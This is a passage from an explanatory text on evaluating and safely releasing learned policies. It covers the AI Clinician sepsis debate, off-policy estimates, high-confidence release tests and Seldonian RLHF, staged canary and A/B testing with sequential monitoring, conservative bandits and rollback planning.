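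Every four hours, the system sorted each patient's condition into one of 750 states and chose among five dose levels each for fluid and vasopressors. The training reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. The resulting policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Its estimated value, using self-normalised importance sampling, was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had been close to the recommended ones.

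Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom, including Komorowski, also worked on the AI Clinician, had described problems with both kinds of evidence a few months earlier. The group trained a similar policy on records from the same hospital and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had received the recommended treatment at every step, so the other 99% had a weight of zero and the usual effective sample size can be no higher than 25. Those 25 also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

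In tests on known policies, one importance-sampling method ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, including the doctors' own. Very sick patients almost always receive treatment, so the untreated patients who remained in the calculation were mostly at low risk. A fitted model valued the learned policy at about 70, but because of discounting, even a policy that saved every patient would score only about 50 for stays of average length.

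Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations was also unreliable evidence that the policy was good. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. All three graphs had a similar U shape, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three policies apart. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which produces much of this pattern whatever the policy recommends.

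Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that giving no drugs had also beaten the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 trial models. They argued that importance sampling ignores difficult cases in which the system would have acted differently from the doctors. They also criticised the four-hour periods, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one period. The summary might then show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug.

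Replying in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs covered only the healthiest patients. But they denied that the same bias explained their result, since their policy recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This overlap is weak for a long stay, because even if doctors followed the advice half of the time, only about one patient in 8,000 would receive the recommended treatment at all 13 steps.

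In their reply, the researchers also reported simulating the doctors' own decisions, for which the result was known. Their model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model reproduced ordinary care, but it doesn't show what would happen to patients given treatment that doctors rarely chose.

Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to include short-term signs such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments which improve such signs can reduce long-term survival, so rewarding those signs could mislead the system. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse and said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested their own model on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. That model's strange advice for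 one patient is therefore weak evidence about the AI Clinician.

The ARISE FLUIDS trial later tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, though not the policy itself. It randomly assigned 1,000 patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, to less fluid with early vasopressors or more fluid with later vasopressors, according to *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (St Emlyn's). A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, apparently about this trial, noted a statistically non-significant trend towards higher mortality with early vasopressors.

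### Early vasopressin

In a newer example, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained and tested a policy for starting vasopressin, a drug that doctors often add when a first vasopressor, norepinephrine, is not enough. They used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's summary of the results, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions had matched the policy.

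Other studies of patient records had similar findings. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes a study where starting vasopressin within six hours was associated with 31% lower odds of death, and says the consistency across methods and health systems strengthens the case. But earlier randomised trials had found a much smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI* cites a combined estimate of 5% lower risk, with a 95% interval from 13% lower to 4% higher, and advises caution about the reinforcement-learning result.

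In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported that a study of 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals had found no benefit from starting vasopressin earlier. The study appears to be VASSPR, a randomised trial that compared starting vasopressin at norepinephrine doses of 0.1 and 0.4. If so, it did not test the learned policy, which adapts to each patient and could still be useful. But the result is evidence against the simpler claim that earlier is better, which several analyses of patient records had supported. Those analyses could have shared hidden confounders, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

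### Recommendation and advertising

Companies that recommend articles or sell advertising can run live tests much more easily than hospitals, so they can check how often their offline estimates were right. Sampling error alone will make some estimates wrong. With a standard error of 2.1 points, as in the returns example, a true gain of one point will appear as a loss about 32% of the time. Hidden causes and changed conditions add errors that the standard error does not include. A company can measure the combined effect by saving each offline estimate and counting how often the live test showed the same direction of change and the same ranking of candidates.

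Like Zhao's news study, *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) included no live test, but it proposes a way to decide which candidates should get one. Shekhar and Howard studied auctions for advertising space, where the floor price is the least an advertiser can pay. Using logs of 53.3 million auction opportunities, they compared the existing floors with 18 rules for raising them. The best rule raised a low floor only when the logged bid was far above it. If bids had stayed the same, this rule would have raised revenue per opportunity by 47.7%, and by 43.9% in a later set of logs.

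Their system assigns each candidate one of four actions: launch, test live, hold or redesign. To reach a live test, a candidate must show a gain in both sets of logs, stay within limits on guard-rail metrics such as lost clicks, and have adequate overlap. A candidate with weak overlap goes back for more data or a new design, however large its estimated gain.

Shekhar and Howard also calculate how a cautious estimate of the gain would change if overlap were worse than it seemed:

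adjusted low estimate = middle estimate − (middle estimate − low estimate)/√s

Here s is the share of the effective sample size that remains. Suppose a candidate has a middle estimate of 10% and a low estimate of 6%. The low estimate falls to 2% if only a quarter of the effective sample remains, and to about −3% if only a tenth remains. The leading floor rule's low estimate stayed positive even with a twentieth. However, the auction logs contained no real probabilities, so Shekhar and Howard simulated them. The result demonstrates the check but doesn't establish that the real logs had enough overlap.

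Shekhar and Howard recommended a live test of the leading rule instead of an immediate launch, because the real probabilities were missing and advertisers might respond to higher floors by bidding less. A 32% loss of revenue from such responses would cancel the gain. Five simpler decision rules, each using only part of the evidence, picked the same candidate and would have launched it at once. This difference is partly due to the design of the comparison, since the full system never approves a launch without live evidence and the simpler rules could not request it. Shekhar and Howard propose recording real probabilities for one to two weeks without changing any prices, then alternating between the old and new floors hour by hour.

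## Turning the estimate into a decision to release or refuse

A candidate's estimated performance can exceed the baseline's by luck, so the shop needs a rule for how large the lead must be. The usual rule uses a lower confidence bound, a value that the candidate's true performance exceeds with a stated probability, such as 95%. The shop releases the candidate if this bound reaches the required performance, and otherwise keeps the September assistant.

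### High-confidence policy improvement

In their 2015 method, Thomas and colleagues combine this rule with the search for a candidate. The user chooses a required level of performance and an error rate δ, and the algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the logs, putting one-fifth in a training set and four-fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance.
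4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required level, and otherwise return "no solution found".

Without the split, the shop would test a candidate on the same flukes that led it to choose that candidate. Suppose it has 20 candidates, each exactly as good as the baseline, and releases one if any of them passes a test with δ = 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The best-looking candidate will also appear, on average, almost 1.9 standard errors better than it is. A training procedure may compare thousands of policies, which makes both problems worse. With the split, only one candidate reaches the test set, so the chance of a wrongful release stays at 5%. Over k releases, however, the chance of at least one mistake can reach kδ, a correction to the original paper given in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML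 2015* (Thomas, 2017).

When searching for a candidate, the algorithm uses the training set to predict the bound that the later test would produce for each policy it evaluates. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated performance among those predicted to pass. This favours policies close to the baseline, which have tighter bounds.

With a small training set, the algorithm may still pick a policy that looks excellent on that set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the candidate with the baseline. They choose the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training set and checks the result on the rest. In a standard simulated task, where a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, the strictest version of the method needed 900 recorded attempts to improve the policy without mixing and 400 with it.

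### A worked release test

Suppose the shop has 12,500 logs and sets aside 10,000 for the test. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no importance weight exceeds 10, so each weighted reward lies between 0 and 10. The candidate's estimated performance is 0.55, and the shop knows the baseline's is 0.50. It sets δ = 0.05 and allows no margin.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound that depends only on the number of logs, n, and the largest possible weighted reward, b:

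estimate − b × √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

Here that is 0.55 − 0.122 = 0.428, so the shop refuses the candidate. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the weighted rewards in the logs:

estimate − √[2 × variance × ln(2/δ) / n] − 7b × ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

If the variance is 0.5, the bound is 0.55 − 0.019 − 0.009 = 0.522, and the shop releases the same candidate on the same evidence. Hoeffding's inequality must hold for the most variable rewards that the range permits. The Bernstein bound uses the observed variance of the rewards, and it divides the range by n instead of √n.

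Both formulas are concentration bounds, which hold at any sample size if the logs are independent and the assumed range of values is correct. But in long interactions the range can be enormous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) recorded 100,000 attempts at a 20-step version of the car task. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the theoretical maximum was about 2.5 billion. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's lower bound was −5.8 million and the empirical Bernstein lower bound was about −130,000.

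The same researchers solved this problem by capping each weighted return. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on true performance. The cap also replaces the theoretical maximum in the formula. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound. With a cap of about 100, the bound rose to 0.154.

Capping is safe only when higher scores are better. If the shop capped a weighted count of wrongly refused refunds, it would underestimate the harm and might release a candidate it should have stopped. It should instead give a reward of 1 to each conversation without a wrongful refusal and calculate a lower bound on the average reward.

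These bounds account only for sampling error. In the earlier example of a hidden cause, a harmful policy had an estimated success rate of 80%. With 10,000 logs, even Hoeffding's lower bound is nearly 78%, which is above the existing arrangement's 73.5%, so the shop would release the policy.

### Tighter but approximate bounds

A bound based on Student's t-test assumes the average follows a bell curve. In the worked example, this bound is 0.538, about 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. The bootstrap instead creates 2,000 new datasets by drawing logs at random, with replacement, and calculates the average of each. Its bound is roughly the value that 5% of these averages fall below, with a correction for skewed data.

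Thomas and colleagues measured how often such bounds are wrong by drawing samples of 20 to 2,000 observations from a skewed distribution 100,000 times. They set the confidence level at 95%. Their concentration bound never exceeded the true average. The t-test bound exceeded it in fewer than 5% of the smaller samples and close to 5% of the larger ones, and the bootstrap bound exceeded it in about 5% at every size. The t-test is cautious on these small samples because an unusually high average often comes from a few very large values, which also raise the measured variance and so lower the bound.

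Choosing policies with the three kinds of bound produced an error rate below 0.6% in the car task, far less than the 5% allowed. There were no errors in a small grid problem or a marketing simulation, but the marketing results came from only ten runs, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence.

### Testing several candidates together

A candidate chosen with a fifth of the data may not be the best one to test. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) therefore evaluates several candidates on the test set. It applies to threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. For example, the shop might hand over any customer whose predicted anger exceeds 0.70 and want to know whether another cutoff would work better.

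CSPI-MT uses the training set to find the cutoff most likely to pass. It then adds cutoffs with larger estimated gains, as long as all of them are predicted to pass together. On the test set, it calculates joint bounds that keep the chance of wrongly passing any cutoff at or below δ, and it returns the best cutoff that passes. With ten unrelated candidates, each bound must be about 2.57 standard errors below the estimate, compared with 1.645 for a single candidate. But cutoffs of 0.70 and 0.71 lead to the same decision for almost every customer, so testing both requires only a slightly larger margin than testing one.

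The method also estimates the difference between each candidate and the baseline directly. The 2015 method compares the candidate with a fixed number, but a company usually has to estimate its baseline's performance too. Comparing the policies on the same logs can remove a lot of noise. Suppose the two policies differ in only 5% of conversations, where the baseline picks between two replies at random and the candidate always picks the first. With 10,000 logs and a success rate of about 70%, the standard error is 0.50 percentage points for the candidate's estimated performance but only 0.19 points for the estimated difference, because the outcomes of the other 95% of conversations cancel out.

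Cho and colleagues tested what happens when no cutoff is better than the baseline. Simply releasing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain was a mistake more than 80% of the time. Every method with a release test stayed within its permitted error rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%.

They also compared how often the methods found a real improvement. On two simulated datasets at δ = 0.05, CSPI-MT passed a cutoff more than twice as often as the 2015 method with a t-test, and it did so about 50% more often on data from a French trial of job-search counselling. The simulations favoured CSPI-MT somewhat, because the researchers gave it the correct form of model for predicting outcomes.

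The 2015 method with a concentration bound passed none of the cutoffs, although at least half were better than the baseline. This comparison exaggerates the weakness of such bounds, because Cho and colleagues used a form of Hoeffding's inequality instead of the capped bound. At δ = 0.05 on the French data, their formula subtracts nearly 10 percentage points from the estimated gain in employment, so only a very large improvement could have passed.

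### Goal and guard-rail metrics together

SNPL, a 2025 method by Cho and colleagues, tests policies on every guard-rail metric at once without splitting the data. It calculates a lower bound for each policy on each metric, then adds random noise to the policy's worst bound before deciding whether to keep it. Because of the noise, changing any one record barely affects the chance of keeping a particular policy, so the selection cannot depend closely on flukes in the data. SNPL then recalculates the bounds for the kept policies, without noise and at a slightly stricter error rate. It returns the policy with the best goal metric among those that pass every guard-rail.

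One test of SNPL used a company's trial of text messages, with 2,949 possible policies and two guard-rails. User retention could not fall, and costs could rise by at most 50%. Testing every policy on both metrics requires 5,898 comparisons. If the permitted error rate of 10% is divided equally among them, each bound has to be 4.15 standard errors below its estimate. SNPL kept at most ten policies, which reduces the gap to about 2.65 standard errors, even though SNPL has to use a stricter total error rate of about 8%.

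With 12,000 records and bounds that hold at any sample size, SNPL found a policy to release in 99.3% of runs. The other methods did so in at most 34% of runs. None of the policies that SNPL released broke a limit.

Splitting the data worked badly when the samples were small. With 500 records or fewer and approximate bounds, up to 44% of the policies that passed broke a limit. The worst version used three-quarters of the records to choose a policy, which left at most 125 for the test. (The 44% is a share of released policies, while the permitted 10% applies to all runs, including those that released nothing.)

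SNPL suits problems with many policies and small effects. In a simulation with 2,500 policies but clearer effects, its noise did more harm than good, and it found a policy to release in only 20% of runs. Testing all 2,500 with a standard correction found one in 54% of runs, and using a quarter of the data to choose a candidate did so in 51%.

### Keeping the baseline for uncertain cases

A release test can accept some of a candidate's changes and reject others. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a new policy abstain for some people, who then get whatever the baseline would have given them. The new policy abstains where good policies disagree, whereas SPIBB falls back on the baseline where there are few examples.

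The algorithm first finds the policy that looks best on half the training data, along with others that look almost as good. For each near-best policy, it creates a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the training data to choose among these versions, giving a small bonus for each abstention. The researchers try several bonuses and test the resulting policies on separate data, using a stricter error rate to account for the repeated tests.

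Abstaining can help a real improvement pass. Suppose the baseline picks one of two replies at random, and a candidate always gives the first. This raises the success rate by 4 percentage points for parcel complaints, which make up 30% of cases, and doesn't change it for the rest, so the overall gain is 1.2 points. With 10,000 test logs and a success rate of about 70%, the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.84 points. If the estimate is exactly right, the 95% lower bound is −0.2, and the shop refuses the candidate. If the candidate changes only the parcel replies, the gain is the same but the standard error falls to 0.46 points, so the lower bound rises to +0.4 and the candidate passes.

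Sawarni and colleagues ran more than 2,000 simulated tests with δ = 0.05, and their method returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of them. With 500 or fewer records, simply testing the policy with the highest estimated performance worked better. With 1,000 or more, abstention improved on the baseline most often and by the largest amount. The method handles only two actions, so the shop would have to extend it to cover a full set of replies.

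### The Seldonian framework

The same kind of test can control many other harms. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), proposed a general framework in which the user defines a measure g that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g of the returned solution ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The SPI criterion is a special case in which g is the baseline's performance minus ζ minus the new policy's performance. A university that predicts applicants' grades might instead define g as the difference between the average errors for men and women, minus the largest difference it would accept. The researchers studied grade prediction with data on 43,303 students, and UMass Amherst notes that a university could use such predictions to filter applications. The researchers also tried the framework on diabetes treatment,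 but Stanford News (2019) reported that they were not ready to test that algorithm on real people.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls algorithms of this type Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The paper explains that Seldon lived in a world where fixed laws had failed to control robots adequately, and that he solved a problem that would probably have required probabilistic limits.

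A Seldonian algorithm can return "no solution found" when it lacks enough evidence that an update would satisfy the user's limit. The baseline then stays in use, so in practice this answer is only as safe as the baseline, even though it is defined as safe within the framework.

### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the framework to language models. Like Safe RLHF, their method learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set, then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while satisfying

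average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

After training, the language model answers the test prompts and the cost model scores its answers. The test does not need importance weights because the answers come from the language model being tested. The method returns the language model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise returns no solution.

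The factor K makes the search for a candidate deliberately pessimistic. It adds four times the allowance for chance in one training batch to twice the allowance in the final test. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5, each batch contains 64 answers, the test uses 4,000 prompts and δ is 0.1. A language model then passes the final test if its average cost is about 0.1 below the limit, but the training target is about 3.4 below it. A model that meets this target should therefore pass easily.

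The researchers ran this procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. None of the resulting models broke the limit. But every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would stop a bad one. Also, a method that failed 9.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures in 30 runs.

With Llama 3.2 3B, they tried five limits, once each. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest. They also used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29. Any improvement in the answers must come from the changes to training, because the final test only accepts or rejects the finished model.

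The guarantee covers only the average score that a learned cost model gives to answers on prompts like those in the sample, so the answers may still be harmful. If the cost model gives a low score to a false promise that a parcel will arrive tomorrow, testing on more prompts will only measure that low score more precisely. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if users send different prompts, for example by rewording harmful requests to avoid detection.

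Even a limit of 0 does not mark a natural boundary between harmless and harmful answers, because the cost model learns only from comparisons of which of two answers to a prompt is more harmful. Adding 5 to all of its scores would fit those comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

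### Whether strict tests refuse too much

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that the bounds in these tests can require too much data for use in robotics. In the marketing simulation in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, even with the capped bound, the researchers needed two million recorded user histories to certify a policy that raised clicks per user from 0.0765 to 0.086, a gain of 12%. The website behind the simulation had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but the shop, at 50,000 conversations a month, would need more than three years to collect two million.

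A better bound is part of the answer. The table shows how many test logs the candidate would need in order to pass in the worked example, where weights go up to 10 and the variance is 0.5.

| Bound | Estimated gain of 5 points | Estimated gain of 1 point | Gain of 1 point, with ζ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 60,000 | 1.5 million | 166,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4,200 | 53,000 | 8,900 |
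| t-test | 540 | 13,500 | 1,500 |

For a five-point gain, the t-test needs less than 1% of the data that Hoeffding's inequality needs. But a candidate whose true gain equals the figure in the table would pass only about half the time, because its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. With the t-test, the shop would need about 2.3 times as many logs to raise that chance to 80%.

A wider margin also reduces the data needed, but it lets more bad candidates through. With ζ = 0.02, a one-point gain passes the empirical Bernstein test with about a sixth of the data.

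The shop can also collect more informative data. In the earlier returns example, the baseline explained the form to 10% of customers and the candidate would explain it to 90%. If the shop raised the baseline's share to 30% for a month, the variance of the weighted rewards would fall from 4.5 to 1.3, so it could reach the same precision with less than a third of the logs. But more customers would get a worse reply if explaining the form turned out not to help.

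These remedies work best for single replies. In long conversations, the curse of horizon can still require more data than the shop can collect, in which case the shop would do better to test a smaller update.

A test can have a high refusal rate because it is too strict or because no candidate is better than the baseline. The shop can check whether the test is too strict by simulating candidates with known gains and counting how many pass. If the shop can quickly undo a bad release, it could reasonably use the t-test. A company that can't do so has more reason to collect the extra data that an empirical Bernstein bound needs.

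## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

A confidence bound based on September's logs can't show how customers will react to conversations that the September assistant never had. To find out, the shop has to let customers use the candidate. The shop can limit any harm by starting with a few customers and keeping the September assistant available so that it can switch back.

### From shadow running to full release

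In shadow running, the candidate receives live messages and drafts replies, but customers see only the baseline's replies. This can reveal faults that don't show up in stored test cases, such as an order field that is missing from live data or a parcel database that responds too slowly at busy hours. Customers face almost no risk, as long as engineers have disconnected the candidate from any system that it could use to take actions, such as the refund system. However, as with replayed logs, the shop doesn't learn how customers would respond to the candidate's replies.

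The next stage is a canary test, which *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* describes as a controlled experiment that randomly assigns users to the current software or a release candidate. If the shop gives the candidate 1% of its 50,000 monthly conversations, it will handle 500 a month, or about 17 a day. These conversations provide the first evidence of how customers react to the candidate. The test exposes few customers to it, but a wrongful refusal harms each of them as much as it would after a full release. The test may also miss rare faults. A failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500.

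An A/B test is a similar randomised comparison with larger groups, so it can detect smaller differences. Because chance decides which version a customer gets, a hidden cause such as the customer's tone can't systematically favour either version, and a courier strike affects both groups. But thousands of customers may get worse service. The shop should randomly assign whole customers, not single messages, so that nobody gets both versions in one conversation.

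*Practical Improvements of A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2025) points out that the usual analysis of an A/B test assumes one user's treatment doesn't affect another's. The shop's handover queue breaks this assumption. If the candidate hands over twice as many customers but serves only 5% of them, the queue will hardly grow, and any delay will affect both groups equally. The problem appears only when the shop expands the candidate's share, perhaps to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. During the expansion, the shop should watch the total waiting time as well as the difference between the groups. It should also allow time at each stage for delayed complaints, such as those about false delivery promises.

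After the expansion, the shop can keep 5% of customers on the September version for a month. If success then falls in both groups, the update is probably not the cause. But the customers on the September version miss any improvement the update brings.

### How many conversations it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the baseline solves 60% of cases and the candidate really solves 57%. The shop wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. It also wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. With equal groups, the number of cases needed for each version is

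(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 3,300

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The size of the fall is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases.

| Candidate's true success rate | Cases needed per version | Chance of noticing with 500 per version |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 3,300 | 25% |
| 55% | 1,200 | 48% |
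| 50% | 300 | 94% |
| 40% | 75 | over 99% |

A small canary test therefore usually catches a broken candidate but often misses one that is only slightly worse. With 500 cases per version, the test would miss the three-point fall three times out of four. At 50,000 conversations a month, that fall would leave 1,500 more customers without a solution each month.

The shop therefore shouldn't expand the release just because no alarm has gone off. It can first require evidence that the candidate is no more than two points worse, using a lower confidence bound as in the release test. With 500 cases per version, a candidate as good as the current version would pass only 16% of the time, so the shop would usually have to collect more data before expanding.

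Giving the candidate a smaller group than the baseline exposes fewer people to it. If the candidate serves 10% of customers and the baseline serves the rest, the candidate needs only about 1,900 conversations to reach the same statistical power as an equal split, because the large baseline group gives a precise figure for comparison. But the test takes 11 days instead of four.

### Running both versions on the same cases

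As in the release test, comparing both versions on the same cases removes much of the noise, because only the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails affect the result. If the candidate breaks 5% of cases and fixes 2%, the shop needs about 480 cases to detect the three-point fall, instead of the 3,300 per version it would need without pairing. If the candidate breaks 10% and fixes 7%, the shop needs about 1,200. Pairing would not reduce the number of cases needed per version if the two versions made their mistakes independently.

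This works for stored test cases and for shadow replies that a person or program can grade, but not directly for customers' reactions, because each customer receives only one reply.

Sakhi and colleagues recover some of the advantage in a live test by using the probabilities that each version gives to the logged replies. The ordinary comparison ignores those probabilities, so it is as noisy when the two versions are identical as when they have nothing in common. Their estimator gives no weight to outcomes where both versions would have acted the same way. If the shop's two versions always gave the same reply in 90% of conversations and never did in the other 10%, and that 10% accounted for the whole three-point fall, the number of cases needed would drop from 3,300 per version to about 590. An assistant that writes its own replies would benefit less, because importance weights vary so much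 for long texts.

### Checking a test while it runs

The figure of 3,300 assumes that the shop looks at the result once, after collecting all the data. But the shop will want to check every day so that it can stop a harmful test, and each check is another chance for an unlucky run to look like a regression. If the versions are equally good and the shop applies the 5% test at ten evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17%. With 30 daily checks it is nearly 25%, and with unlimited checking a false alarm is eventually certain. A shop that stops as soon as the candidate looks better has the same problem.

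Sequential tests solve this by using limits that hold at all times at once. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the shop treats the baseline's 60% success rate as known and wants to detect a fall to 57%. Each failure by the candidate multiplies the score by 0.43/0.40 = 1.075, and each success multiplies it by 0.57/0.60 = 0.95. If the candidate's true rate is also 60%, the average multiplier is

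0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 1.075 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can check after every conversation and restore the baseline if the score reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

If the candidate really solves 57% of cases, the alarm comes after about 1,600 conversations on average, or about ten days if it serves 10% of customers. By then, it will have left about 48 more cases unsolved than the baseline would have. If it solves only 40%, the alarm comes after about 130 conversations, or less than a day. But if it solves 59%, the score tends to shrink and usually never reaches 20, because the multipliers are calculated for a larger fall. Other sequential tests instead average over many possible sizes of fall.

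At a 1% share, it would still take about 1,600 conversations with the 57% candidate to set off the alarm, and collecting them would take more than three months. A smaller share therefore slows detection without reducing the number of customers required for the test. A smaller share helps most when the shop cannot act immediately. For each day of delay, the 40% candidate would leave about 330 more cases unsolved if it served everyone, but only about three if it served 1%.

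Always-valid confidence intervals apply the same idea to the size of the difference, but they are wider. One standard type is at least 55% wider than an ordinary 95% interval, so it needs at least 2.4 times as much data to match the ordinary interval's precision.

Netflix has used sequential canary tests that stop automatically, and *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that they detected bugs and performance regressions. These tests compare whole distributions instead of only averages, so they can detect a change in the slowest cases even when the average stays the same. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a test for counts of events such as errors. If two equally reliable versions get equal traffic, the next error is equally likely to come from either, even as total traffic and errors rise and fall.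 A long run of errors mostly from the new version is therefore evidence of a regression.

### Conservative bandits

An A/B test keeps its groups fixed until someone changes them. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between actions, sees only the reward of the action it chose, and adjusts its choices after each result. Ordinary bandit algorithms try every option freely at first, which could be expensive for the shop.

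Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a limit on the total loss. If μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the share of it that the company will risk, the rule is

total expected reward after t choices ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

Their example is a fictional company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time, so α is 0.1.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), repeats these steps:

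1. Calculate upper and lower confidence bounds on the average reward of each action.
2. Select the action with the highest upper bound, which is the most promising one.
3. Add up the lower bounds for all the actions so far and this one.
4. Take the selected action if the total satisfies the rule, and otherwise use the baseline.

Suppose the shop's baseline solves 60% of cases and α is 0.1. The rule then requires an average of 0.54 successes per conversation, so each use of the baseline adds 0.06 to a reserve. An untested reply might never succeed, so trying it once could take 0.54 from the reserve. The shop must therefore use the baseline nine times before its first experiment. If later evidence raises the lower bound for the new reply to 0.50, each trial takes 0.04 from the reserve. The algorithm also applies the new bound to past trials, which returns some of what they took. Once the lower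 bound passes 0.54, the shop can use the reply without drawing on the reserve.

The cost of this caution is slower learning, which researchers measure as regret, the reward lost compared with choosing the best action from the start. For n choices between the baseline and K alternatives, the regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB has the first term, and the rule adds the second. Halving α doubles the added cost, but that cost becomes less important over time because the first term grows much faster. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A simpler method, which uses only the baseline until its reserve covers every possible later loss, would instead multiply the first term by about 1/(αμ₀), or 17 in this example.

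The rule is a weak guard against later regressions because it counts all past rewards. If the shop spent a year solving 70% of cases while its baseline would have solved 60%, it could then fail every customer for more than three months without breaking the rule. A good learner would change course much sooner, but the rule doesn't require it to. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected loss to an amount that grows logarithmically with time, whereas a 10% allowance grows in proportion to the number of customers.

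Wu and colleagues' main rule also applies to expected rewards, so an unlucky run could still put the actual total below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to rewards actually received, assuming that the baseline's reward is fixed. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that in longer interactions, where an action changes later situations, no algorithm can guarantee that its actual rewards will never fall below the baseline's. The shop could apply the original rule to single replies, using the extension in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) to account for each customer's details, but applying it to whole conversations would be harder.

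### What makes a rollback possible

To roll back its October update, the shop needs a complete copy of the September assistant. This includes the model's weights, the prompt, the settings and the versions of any tools and documents the assistant used. Engineers should restore these together, because a prompt written for the October model may work badly with the September one. If the shop rents its model from another company, it also needs to know how long that company will keep the old version available.

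The old version must be able to read any data stored since the update. Suppose the October assistant saves a summary of each customer's history in a new format. After a rollback, the September assistant might ignore the summary or misread it. The shop can avoid this by saving both formats until it no longer expects to roll back. It should also record which version handled each conversation, so it can still use the logs for off-policy evaluation.

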